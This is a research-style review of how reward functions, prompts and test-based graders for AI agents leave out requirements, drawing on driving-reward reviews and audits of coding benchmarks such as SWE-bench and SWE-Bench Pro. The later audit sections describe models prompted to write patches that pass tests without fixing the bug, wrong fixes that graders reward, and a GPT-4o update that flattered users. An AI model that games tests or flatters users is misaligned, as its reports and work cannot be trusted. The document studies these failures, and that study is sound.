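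Customers who list what they want tend to mention only the first group. They don't ask for delights they don't expect, and they leave out the must-be qualities because it doesn't occur to them that a product could lack them. Kano's questionnaire therefore asks customers how they would feel if the product had a quality and how they would feel if it did not. If they would be indifferent to having the quality but would dislike its absence, it is a must-be quality.

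Several of the architects' accounts fit this explanation. One client never said that web pages had to load within two seconds, then complained when they didn't. The architects took things for granted as well. One described performance and security as "default requirements of any project". Another had not thought about document security because Microsoft's SharePoint, which stored the documents, was supposed to handle it. None of the 13 architects mentioned checking security, though 11 said the finished system met all its non-functional requirements.

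But Kano's idea predicts that people will omit whatever seems obvious, which includes many functional requirements. People rarely write that an exported file should open, for example. Almost any test of an export feature opens the file, so the grader covers that requirement even though nobody stated it. But an ordinary test doesn't check whether one customer can guess another's download link. Unwritten functional requirements can therefore affect the reward by accident more easily than unwritten security requirements can.

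The NaPiRE figures are also some evidence against Kano's explanation. Security is one of the clearest must-be qualities in software, yet it was omitted at one of the lowest rates. Companies may have learned from earlier breaches to write security requirements down. If so, people leave a must-be quality unstated only until its absence has caused enough trouble.

### Rules that belong to no single feature

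Cross-cutting concerns can disappear for a different reason. Kiczales and colleagues had described program properties that don't fit inside any one unit of code. In 1999, Peri Tarr and colleagues gave a more general account in *N Degrees of Separation*. A programming language or design method generally makes developers divide a system in one main way, such as by function or by type of data, and whatever doesn't follow that division ends up scattered across the parts. Tarr and colleagues called this the "tyranny of the dominant decomposition".

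Specifications also have a dominant decomposition, usually the list of features. Suppose an online shop has 30 features, each with its own description, and every feature must follow the same access rules. Even if each writer remembers to include the rules 95% of the time, the chance that all 30 descriptions include them is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%.

The usual remedy is to put such rules in a separate chapter. In the survey by Eckhardt and colleagues, 91 practitioners documented quality requirements, and 77 of them kept these apart from functional requirements. Some said they did this because quality requirements cut across functions. They liked having the information in one place and thought it made people more aware of the requirements. But some found it expensive to trace links between the two sets, and some reported that people neglected or forgot the quality requirements.

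When a rule is in a separate chapter, somebody has to write it only once, but the developer of each feature has to remember that the chapter exists. A training task made from one pull request may include the feature's description but not the chapter, so the agent has to infer the rule from the surrounding code.

There is less evidence for cross-cutting concerns than for maintainability or safety. Neither NaPiRE nor the interviews with architects count them as a group, so the case rests on the mechanism and on practitioners' comments. The studies' categories also don't separate cross-cutting requirements from local ones. Access control, for example, counts as security whether it applies to one screen or all of them.

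### The dispute over "non-functional"

Eckhardt and colleagues found that three-quarters of the requirements labelled non-functional describe behaviour, which is the main objection to treating these requirements as a distinct kind. Of the 530 they studied, 117 (22%) described ordinary functions and were misclassified. About half described behaviour visible from outside the system, so testers could have written system tests for them. The researchers argue that the label itself does harm, because companies test requirements less thoroughly when they call them non-functional. The 117 misclassified requirements therefore risked being tested too little because of their label.

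Experts don't agree on how to divide up non-functional requirements either. *Rethinking the Notion of Non-Functional Requirements* (2005) compares several schemes. One standard lists performance separately from "attributes" such as reliability and security, while one author treats all non-functional requirements as qualities. When Eckhardt and colleagues tried out their own scheme, people who classified requirements independently agreed so seldom that the team revised the scheme and then did the final classification as a pair, discussing each requirement.

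The label "non-functional" is therefore a poor predictor of what a reward omits. If teams neglect these requirements because of the label, rewriting them as behaviour and moving them into the main list could remove much of the gap. Narrower questions may predict omissions better, such as whether the requirement includes a number, whether a short run of the program would reveal a violation, and whether it belongs to a single feature. A short run often wouldn't reveal a maintainability violation. In the 11 specifications, maintainability was the only quality where the largest share of requirements described internal structure or behaviour.

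The objection doesn't show that omissions are random, though, because Eckhardt and colleagues could classify only what people had written down. Suppose a company has equal numbers of requirements about behaviour and about other matters, and writes down 60% of the first and 20% of the second. Its specification will then be 75% behavioural, the proportion Eckhardt and colleagues found. The same proportion would result if three-quarters of all requirements were behavioural and people forgot both sorts equally often. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a list of the requirements that nobody wrote down.

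### What language models do with unstated requirements

An experiment can supply such a list, because the researchers decide what to leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, did this with the prompts that developers write for language models. They compiled 20 requirements for each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) from published prompts, a model's suggestions about what might go wrong, and mistakes in actual outputs. They kept a requirement if at least one of three people judged it important.

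Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and the selection rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. Scripts or a second model then checked the outputs against all 20. In a sample that people also checked, the second model's judgements matched theirs 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which outputs met it by 22.6% on average, and by as much as 93.1%. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of outputs. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, which apply only in certain situations. For example, a travel adviser should mention visas only when the trip crosses a border. Yang and colleagues suggest that models learn common formatting preferences during training, whereas special cases are hard to anticipate.

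Developers were not good at judging which requirements they needed to state. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from real prompts even when the prompt omitted them, so developers had apparently written down things the model would have done anyway.

The main comparison used GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3, and newer models probably infer more unstated requirements. o3-mini, a reasoning model, met more of them than Llama 3.3 did. The gap between format requirements and special cases may remain even after the percentages change, because a model can more easily learn a practice that suits almost every task than a rule that depends on the details of one.

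#### When the model changes

A model can meet a requirement without being told to, then stop meeting it after an update. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When a prompt left out a requirement, an update lowered the success rate by more than 20% in 5.9% of cases, almost twice the share for stated requirements. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. A developer who had tested the May version but never written the requirement down would have had no reason to test for it again.

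Such an update involves more training, and further reinforcement learning of an agent also changes the model. The experiment didn't isolate the cause of the declines, so it can't show that a reward produced them. But it does show that a model's good default behaviour on an unstated requirement is weak evidence that the next version will behave as well.

#### Why stating everything didn't work

Writing every requirement into the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because models meet each requirement less often when the prompt states many. When a prompt stated only one requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. If misses were independent, an output would meet all 19 requirements about 78% of the time at the 98.7% rate, but less than 5% of the time at GPT-4o's 85.0% rate.

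Some requirements conflicted. For example, the request for a skimmable product description clashed with other formatting rules. But the models also got worse at meeting many requirements that had no obvious conflict. Llama's success at mentioning transport options fell by 63.9%, and GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples fell by 81.3%. The researchers attribute these declines to the models' limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

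Yang and colleagues then had a program search for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt. The program tended to drop those that the model met by default. In tests on Llama, the shorter prompts improved average accuracy across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8% and used over 40% fewer tokens. They recommend continuing to check every known requirement, including those left out of the prompt. A grader can do this without lengthening the prompt, but an agent in training then has to discover the unstated requirements by trial and error.

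## What published reward functions contain: reviews of the literature

A written requirement can still be missing from the reward. Papers on reinforcement learning usually describe their reward functions, at least roughly, so literature reviews can compare many designs and identify what most of them leave out. Such reviews exist for self-driving cars and, more recently, for software.

### Rewards for driving

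In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues reviewed 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to train driving agents. They devised eight sanity checks for reward functions and studied ten of the papers closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details.

Knox and colleagues list many requirements for a good drive: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. They check, among other things, whether a reward lacks any attribute of this sort. They don't report how many rewards failed this check, but their appendix describes all ten rewards they studied closely, so a count is possible. The table below counts a requirement as present if the reward has any term for it, including a penalty when a violation ends the episode.

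| What the reward measures | Rewards, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Progress, speed or time taken | 10 |
| Position on the road or lane changes | 8 |
| Collisions | 8 |
| Smoothness, through acceleration or steering | 2 |
| Red lights | 2 |
| Fuel, vehicle wear or pollution | 0 |

Of the two rewards without a collision term, one was for a racing game and the other for a task in which collisions appeared to be impossible. Every reward covers the functional requirement of getting somewhere. Most leave out comfort, which is a non-functional requirement, and red lights, which are covered by traffic laws that apply to the whole drive.

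A reward function can also include a requirement but give it almost no weight. In the reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, each metre of progress earns 1 point. According to Knox and colleagues, the term for collision damage subtracts at most 0.00002 points, so a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress offsets the largest possible damage penalty.

#### The crash risk a reward accepts

Another check compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car. Knox and colleagues could estimate both scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher score.

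CIRL, one of the seven, adds the car's speed in km/h to the reward ten times a second, so driving half a kilometre at 60 km/h takes 30 seconds and earns 18,000 points. Subtracting 100 for hitting another vehicle and 1,000 for a second in the oncoming lane leaves 16,900. A parked car gets 0. A completed trip earns 36,000, so the reward still favours arriving safely, but most of the reward the agent loses by crashing is what it would have earned by driving on. The seven also include the racing game, and real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

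The other two rewards score the parked car above the crash. Knox and colleagues therefore asked how much crash risk each would accept in return for a chance of arriving. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and staying parked score equally well when

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One of the two rewards is for crossing an intersection. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes four seconds and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit. The three scores are then

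- arrival: 1 − 20 × 0.01 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 10 × 0.01 = −10.1
- parked: −100 × 0.01 = −1

and the equation gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

Driving therefore scores better than staying parked unless the car crashes on more than 16.5% of trips, about one in six. At that rate, a car making crossings of about 20 metres would collide once every 110 metres.

The strictest of the nine rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, allows one collision every 1.02 km. That is 2,000 times as often as drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds crash, according to a rough estimate by Knox and colleagues. (The 1.02 km figure uses the full formula's crash score of about −2,342. The appendix prints −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed.)

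The estimate for drunk teenagers comes to roughly 2,000 km per collision. The intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000, instead of 10, to require that level of safety. Designers have a reason to avoid such large penalties, because an agent that still drives badly may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent driver, or raising the penalty as the agent improves. Without a remedy like these, a reward can penalize collisions and still fall far short of ensuring that they are rare.

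#### Why the gaps survive

In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes, so lack of room for more terms doesn't explain the omissions. Adding such hints is called reward shaping, and researchers do it because it can speed up learning. But a hint can be wrong for the situation. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

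The way researchers tune rewards may explain more of the omissions. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until they were satisfied with how the agent drove. This procedure should catch any omission with visible effects during testing. A team will notice a car that drives in circles to collect points, but probably not one that burns 10% more fuel or crashes once in 2,000 km.

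#### Comfort in later rewards

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted the terms in driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Of the roughly 30 papers it discusses, nine had no comfort term. Each of the others covered only part of comfort, such as hard acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). Terms for traffic rules mostly dealt with basics such as staying in the lane and keeping to the speed limit. About a dozen papers used the same penalty for every collision, so they penalized a low-speed bump as much as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

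The two reviews cover some of the same papers, so the second only partly confirms the first. The second review explains the missing comfort terms by saying that no existing standard defines comfort in a form that suits a reward. The industry standard measures vibrations that reach the passenger's spine. But a simulator can report acceleration and jerk at every step, and some of the papers used them, so difficulty of measurement can't be the whole reason the nine left comfort out.

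### Rewards for software

Masud and colleagues list 54 papers in the appendix to their survey of rewards for software tasks and mark which of five reward types each paper uses. The counts below include a paper under every type it uses, so they add up to more than 54. Some counts are approximate because the survey's table and text classify a few papers differently.

| Reward type | What earns a high score | Papers, out of 54 |
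|---|---|---|
| Execution | The code compiles, runs or passes tests | about 35 |
| Similarity | The output resembles a reference solution | 17 |
| Preference | A learned model or other judge rates the output highly | about 13 |
| Retrieval | The agent finds or ranks the right items | 7 |
| Coverage | Test inputs reach new parts of a program | 3 at most |

About two-thirds of the papers base the reward on running the program. CodeRL, a typical example, gives 1 if the program passes all its tests, −0.3 if it fails any, −0.6 if it crashes and −1 if it doesn't compile. These four levels give the agent more information than pass or fail, but they measure only whether the program works.

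A reward's type does not show which qualities it covers, since a test can check speed and a judge can look for security holes. A stricter count includes a reward only if the survey describes a term that scores the resulting code for the quality being counted.

By that rule, two of the 54 rewards include efficiency. Pearl speeds up programs and earns its reward from the measured improvement. RePair fixes bugs, and its ranking of outcomes puts a program that exceeds its time or memory limit level with one that gives a wrong answer. (EffiReasonTrans also has an "efficiency" term, but the term is based on length, not on how fast the translated program runs.)

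Two rewards include security. Vul-R2 repairs vulnerabilities, and a judge decides whether each patch is correct. SecCoderX generates code and uses a reward model trained to recognise vulnerabilities. Other papers in the survey's security category reward an agent for locating known flaws or for producing text that resembles a reference.

None of the rewards described in the survey has an explicit term for readability. The closest is Refactor-RL, which checks that the agent moved a block of code into its own function as intended. Readability may also implicitly affect the scores that some preference models give. The survey summarises most papers in a few sentences, so the original rewards may contain terms that it doesn't mention.

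In all these cases except RePair, the rewarded quality is what the task aims to improve. When the task is to write a program, fix an ordinary bug or resolve an issue, the survey describes no reward with a term for security or readability. Researchers seem to reward a quality when they are studying it, and otherwise to rely on whether the code works.

#### What similarity can cover

A reward for similarity to a reference solution could in principle cover requirements that nobody listed. If the reference is secure and follows the project's conventions, an agent that imitates it closely will tend to write code with the same qualities. SWE-RL trains an agent on repository issues with such a reward, giving −1 for badly formatted output and otherwise a score from 0 to 1 for closeness to the reference.

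Such a score gives every difference about the same weight. Suppose two patches of 200 tokens (words or fragments of words) each differ from the reference in four, so that a simple overlap score is 98% for both. One uses a different variable name, while the other inserts the user's input directly into a database command, which lets an attacker rewrite the command.

Security researchers have found the same problem in another kind of training. Kadam (2026) explains in *Beyond Passing Tests* that secure and insecure programs often differ in only a few tokens, so a training signal spread over the whole program dilutes the difference. Several methods therefore apply the signal only to the tokens that affect security. Someone must first identify those tokens, so the security requirement is no longer unlisted.

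#### Which papers the survey leaves out

Masud and colleagues favoured papers whose main contribution was the design of the reward. They omitted papers that used a standard reward, such as a plain test suite, without analysing it. The 54 papers in the survey therefore overrepresent unusual rewards. The share of papers that reward only working code is probably higher among all papers that train agents on software tasks than it is in the survey.

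### Studies that set out to improve quality

Omissions should be rarest among researchers who care about more than correctness. Kadam reviewed 628 studies, published between July 2021 and October 2026, of techniques for making code from language models more readable, efficient or secure. The review included only studies that measured at least one of these qualities in the generated code.

Even in this group, only 70 studies (11%) measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve, while 526 (84%) measured correctness. The figures are similar for techniques that change the model through training: of 124 such studies, 15 (12%) measured another quality and 114 (92%) measured correctness. If a team trains a model to write more secure code, its paper will usually report whether the code still works but not whether it became slower or harder to read.

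These percentages describe what researchers measured, not what they rewarded. Some of the training studies used no reward and instead taught the model from selected examples. Kadam found that training studies often apply a quality standard to the training data but then measure only whether the generated code is correct. A requirement can therefore influence an agent without appearing in any reward, although later reinforcement learning then does nothing to maintain it.

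Across the whole review, 335 studies aimed at efficiency, 182 at security, and 130 at readability or maintainability, with some aiming at more than one. Practitioners, by contrast, put maintainability and readability first in a study by Sun and colleagues that Kadam cites. The NaPiRE respondents often left maintainability undocumented, so it tends to be missing from both specifications and research on training.

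This is probably partly because a computer can time a program but has no comparable way to measure readability. But in one set of measurements that Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% from run to run, while the number of processor instructions varied by 0.03%, so a reward based on running time may reward an agent for chance variation.

When researchers do reward maintainability, they tend to choose something a tool can check. REAL trains a model for both security and maintainability, and checks maintainability with MyPy, a program that looks for inconsistent data types in Python. Code can pass MyPy and still be badly organised, repetitive and hard to follow. REAL also reports that rewarding quality alone led the model to produce empty code or only comments, which contain nothing for the tools to flag. This helps explain why nearly every reward includes correctness, and why other qualities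 are added to it rather than replacing it.

Kadam used a language model to extract the data from the studies and reviewed its decisions. A second person checked a sample and agreed with 86% of the entries. Errors at that rate could move the 11% by several points but would not make it a majority. The review also leaves out reliability and compatibility, on the grounds that small coding tasks seldom allow anyone to measure them, so it has no count for rare-event guarantees.

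### Rewards learned from preferences

Designers who can't write down what they want can ask people to compare answers. They then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r such that the chance of a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Nobody has to list the requirements, so none is left out because someone forgot to list it. But a requirement counts only as far as it affects the raters' choices, and raters may overlook some requirements and give too much weight to features nobody required.

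Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices then scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose they also notice a certain kind of factual error only one time in ten and otherwise choose at random. The accurate answer then wins 55% of the comparisons, so it scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. An agent trained on this reward gains about twice as much from writing at length as from getting the fact right.

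*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) compared people's overall ratings of answers with the specific errors they reported, and found that the overall ratings gave too little weight to factual accuracy. It also varied how assertive the answers were, and found that people reported too few factual errors in answers that sounded confident. Asking raters to check facts separately is therefore only a partial remedy. Kadam cites work by Singhal and colleagues, who found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences.

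An agent may write too much because of its training algorithm rather than its raters. Kadam also cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, is biased towards longer answers, especially wrong ones. It can lengthen answers even when the reward comes from tests.

#### Whether the biases persist

Direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on human ratings is scarcer, but one case involves ChatGPT. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. The following month, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI concluded that its changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

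Much of the other recent work concerns language models that stand in for human raters, and Kadam's review includes several studies of how they judge code. Moon and colleagues found that the scores of every model judge they tested shifted when someone renamed variables or added comments without changing what the program did. In another study, model judges favoured longer explanations of code, while developers preferred shorter ones. The correlation between the readability scores of model judges and those of people was only 0.02 on a set of Python programs and 0.25 on Java programs, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The bias towards length thus persists in at least some automated judges, and replacing people with models does not reliably make the reward reflect readability.

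Far fewer software rewards depend on human judgement than the count of about 13 preference rewards suggests. In Masud and colleagues' survey, AceCoder derives its preferences from how many tests each program passes, aiXcoder's training method pairs reference code with deliberately worsened versions, and Repairity takes its preferences from another language model. The survey describes only one of its 54 papers, CodeMentor, as learning from human experts' rankings, and those experts ranked review comments rather than code. Results about raters of chatbot answers may therefore not carry over to coding agents. Kadam found no study that measured how a length bias in training affects code quality, or that controlled for length when a model judge supplied a reward for readability.

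### Rewards inside companies

Reviews can only cover what people publish, and even academic papers are often incomplete. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one fully described its reward and the rest of its training problem, so they had to ask the researchers about the other nine. Companies that train commercial agents have more reason to keep such details private, because a reward can be a trade secret and publishing it could help people exploit the agent's weaknesses.

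The rewards that companies use could be broader or narrower than published ones. A company with a large security team might scan every patch during training and never mention it. It can also afford to combine tests, model judges and human ratings on a scale few universities could match. But a company that needs many thousands of training environments may prefer plain pass/fail tests because they are cheap to produce. Such tests give researchers little to write a paper about, so the literature could underrepresent them.

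Companies seldom disclose enough to calculate an omission rate. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update, published only after users had complained, identified the signal the company had added and the resulting behaviour, but not the other parts of the reward or their weights.

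## Audits of training environments and their graders

Companies keep most of their rewards private, but researchers have released several sets of training environments with attempts that passed. An auditor can rerun those attempts and look for work the grader should have rejected. Many audits examine benchmarks instead, because benchmark tasks and tests are public. SWE-bench and its successors mostly build their tasks from pull requests and tests hidden from the model, as many training environments do, so faults in their graders are a reasonable guide to faults in rewards.

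### How an audit decides that a grader was wrong

An auditor usually starts by running a passing patch and the reference solution on the same inputs and comparing the results. A difference doesn't prove the patch is wrong. Suppose a task asks for a list of customers with unpaid bills, and the reference sorts the list by name while the patch sorts it by date. Unless the task specifies an order, both are right. A patch that leaves out everyone who owes less than £1 is wrong, even though it may differ from the reference on far fewer inputs.

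Someone therefore has to decide whether the task required what the reference does. Recent audits usually use a language model for this, and models make many mistakes at this kind of work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had a model write tests to catch wrong patches. The reference solution failed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. A model judge then ruled on whether each test caught the patch it was meant to catch. Rajan could check 61 of the positive verdicts by running the code, and 30 were wrong. Auditors now commonly accept a new test as evidence only if the reference passes it.

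### What tests permit and what agents submit

Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the problem. Another model wrote a short program for each task that ran the passing patches and the reference fix on 6 to 12 inputs. On 11 of the tasks (22.4%), at least one passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix. On three more tasks, the only passing patches were copies of the reference fix, so the count would have been 14 without the comparison. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found passing patches that behaved differently for 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs, an average of 57.8%.

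These rates describe what the tests permit when a capable model looks for gaps. They are high partly because the model saw the first 30 lines of the reference, which an agent in training would not see. Without those lines, Sonnet 5.5's average fell to 32.0%. Counting only differences that appear on inputs the issue describes also lowers the rates, to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 repositories.

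Attempts by agents trying to do the job are more informative about training. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks made by inserting bugs into working programs, includes 5,016 attempts that its developers used to train an open coding agent. The agent learned by imitating these attempts rather than by reinforcement learning, but the tests served the same purpose as a reward because only attempts that passed them were included. Rajan set aside patches identical to the reference and examined one differing patch for each of 873 tasks.

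| Standard for a miss | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| A model reviewer judges it a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

The reviewer called 91 of the 169 differences harmless, such as a change in order or formatting, and 18 unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, so the reference is an imperfect standard too. A second model reviewer agreed on 56 of the 60 fixes the first had called wrong and called 32 others wrong, but no person checked the verdicts. The rate of wrong fixes is 6.4% if both reviewers must agree and 10.5% if either is enough.

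By the same method, wrong fixes that the tests approved made up 5.4% of the 485 patches examined in R2E-Gym, a second public training set, and 2.3% of 384 in a set that NVIDIA released in October 2026. These rates don't show whether such errors harm the agent.

Weak tests may also raise agents' benchmark scores slightly. Across 134 agents' published results, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks where Sonnet 5.5's first run found a differing patch than on other tasks of similar difficulty. Most of that gap arose because some tasks are easier to pass, whether honestly or not. A modest effect remained when Rajan pooled the three runs and compared only tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could pass.

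### Judging attempts by what the task requires

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, start from the task's wording. They describe three sets of behaviour, each contained in the next:

tested behaviour ⊆ required behaviour ⊆ reference behaviour

The tests check part of what the task requires, while the reference solution does everything the task requires and also makes incidental choices. In the online shop example, the task requires the export to work for any number of orders, but the tests might check it only with 20. A patch that fails on 21 orders is wrong but could still pass. The reference solution might also name the file "orders.csv", which the task doesn't require, so a patch can use another name and still be correct. Wrong work that passes the tests must therefore break a requirement they don't check.

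Their tool, TestJack, searches for such failures in five steps:

1. An AI agent builds three copies of the repository, one with the attempt's patch, one with the reference and one with neither. Any test that passes on the third copy checks nothing about the fix.
2. The agent breaks the task's instructions into separate requirements and notes which of them the tests cover.
3. It examines the patch for new code that the tests never run, code that works only for the tested cases, and general defects, including security problems.
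4. For each suspected fault it writes a test, which must fail on the attempt and pass on the reference.
5. It writes a report that explains the fault, cites the requirement it breaks and explains why the original tests missed it.

A second agent then rejects any test that checks for something the instructions don't require. The attempt counts as refuted if it fails any remaining test.

Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing attempts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%.

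| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

DeepSWE accounts for 80% of the refutations. Its designers invented 113 tasks and wrote the tests by hand to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from pull requests. Its high rate may be partly due to longer tasks. TestJack's instructions suggest that a task typically breaks down into 15 to 60 requirements. If a passing attempt had a 2% chance of breaking each of 30 requirements unnoticed, it would break at least one about 45% of the time. A test suite can therefore cover most requirements well and still accept many flawed attempts.

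#### Why the estimates differ

Rajan also audited DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542 (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement that the instructions state, which is close to TestJack's 43.5%. But two model reviewers agreed that only 47 of the patches were wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the passing patches.

The two audits used different attempts and different versions of the benchmark, and Rajan left out tasks with known faults, so some of the gap may be real. Much of it probably comes from the last step, in which a model decides whether a difference matters. A cheaper version of TestJack, which reuses each new test on other attempts at the same task, also shows how much the count depends on the method. It refuted 1,863 attempts on three of the benchmarks, only about half of which the full audit had refuted. The audits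 are good evidence that graders accept wrong work, but they don't give a reliable rate.

### Tests that demand too much

Audits that look for both kinds of error find more graders that reject good work than graders that accept bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, examined the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark OpenAI had recommended in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, which went through two separate reviews. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

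The company sorted the faults into four types. Low-coverage tests, which let an incomplete solution pass, affected 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks) according to the agents' review. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% (about 69 tasks). On either count, most of the broken tasks had a different main fault. The other three types can all make a grader fail a correct solution: tests that require particular implementation details, prompts that omit something the tests require, and prompts that point to the wrong behaviour.

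OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified found the same problem. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found that in 35.5% of these tasks, the tests enforced implementation details that the task didn't specify, and in another 18.8%, the tests checked functions that the description never mentioned.

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. They list one main fault for each task. In 141 tasks, the tests checked for something the instructions never stated, and in another 15 the instructions contradicted the tests. Only 34 tasks had insufficient tests as their main fault. Most of the rest had problems in the grading software or its environment. An independent audit of the whole benchmark, described in *swe bench pro is even worse*,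 found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable because they were ambiguous or because their tests were too narrow, sometimes requiring an exact class name.

The problem also occurs in tasks that aren't made from pull requests. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports faults in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, even though reviewers had checked the tasks extensively before release. In 57% of those 28, the instructions and the grader didn't match. In one task, the grader failed any solution that altered a database file by even a single byte, although the instructions didn't forbid changes.

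A reward can therefore leave out some of what people want and also include demands that nobody made. These demands tend to be details of how one accepted solution happened to behave. Most of the 119 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired for unstated requirements needed only a short addition to the instructions, such as an exact value, a piece of text, an ordering or the form of a function call. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports finding tests that expected the original developer's typing errors. Testing for such details doesn't make up for missing checks on security or maintainability.

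#### Why auditors notice strict tests first

The ratio of 141 to 34 probably overstates how much more common strict tests are than weak ones. People have a reason to investigate when a correct solution fails, but an undeserved pass looks like success. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so it would have excluded most tasks that weak tests made easy to pass. To find suspicious tasks, the second audit also used records of failed attempts.

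The counting rules have a similar effect. When Dan and colleagues changed both the instructions and the tests for a task, they classified the task by the change to the instructions. Their engineers wrote no new tests. Buchanan and colleagues had no separate category for graders that accept incomplete work.

Some weak tests remained in both benchmarks after the repairs. When Rajan sampled 100 tasks from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the graders for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch. Rajan confirmed each fault with a new test that the reference solution passed. Rajan also found four wrong attempts that had passed Terminal-Bench 2, and the repaired version fixed none of the gaps that had allowed them to pass.

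The same test suite can be both too strict and too weak. The engineers in OpenAI's second audit often gave one task several labels. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, describes repairing one task whose tests were too strict and another whose tests were too weak. The first task's tests required a description to be stored in a particular internal form. The second task's tests checked only some of the error types that the instructions covered, so they accepted an incomplete patch.

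### What kinds of requirement the tests missed

None of these audits breaks down its wrong passes by kind of requirement, but the published examples can be roughly sorted. The sample is the 20 misses that Rajan, Yao and colleagues and *Longtail-SWE* describe specifically enough to classify. In each, an agent given the ordinary task produced a patch that was rewarded or passed. The sample excludes patches from models instructed to get past the tests, because such patches naturally handle little beyond the tested cases. It also excludes differences that the auditors judged harmless or ambiguous. A fault shared by several patches counts once.

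Each miss has one label. A miss counts as security if the requirement limits access or controls where private data may go. Otherwise, it counts as a missing part if some component, step or place of use doesn't work at all. It counts as an untested input if the feature works for some inputs but not others. Any other miss is a failure to do the main thing the task asked for.

| Kind of miss | Number | Examples |
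|---|---|---|
| Untested input | 6 | Assigning an array to a part of itself gives the wrong result; a statistical sampler fails on skewed distributions |
| Security | 5 | A login service stops requiring an encrypted connection; a cookie goes to every subdomain when it should go to one site |
| Main request | 5 | A random sampler fails on the issue's own example; nobody can decompress a saved snapshot |
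| Missing part | 4 | A registry loads 400 of its 589 components; a feature lacks the database column it needs |

In two of the five failures on the main request, the tests checked only unrelated work that the original developer had included in the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the issue could pass. The Qwen Team also found tests that were unrelated to the task described.

All 20 misses break functional requirements in the sense used here, because each concerns what a program does in a given situation. This includes the security cases, since a rule such as "Send this cookie only over an encrypted connection" is about output and an ordinary test can check it. None of the 20 concerns speed, ease of maintenance or rare failures.

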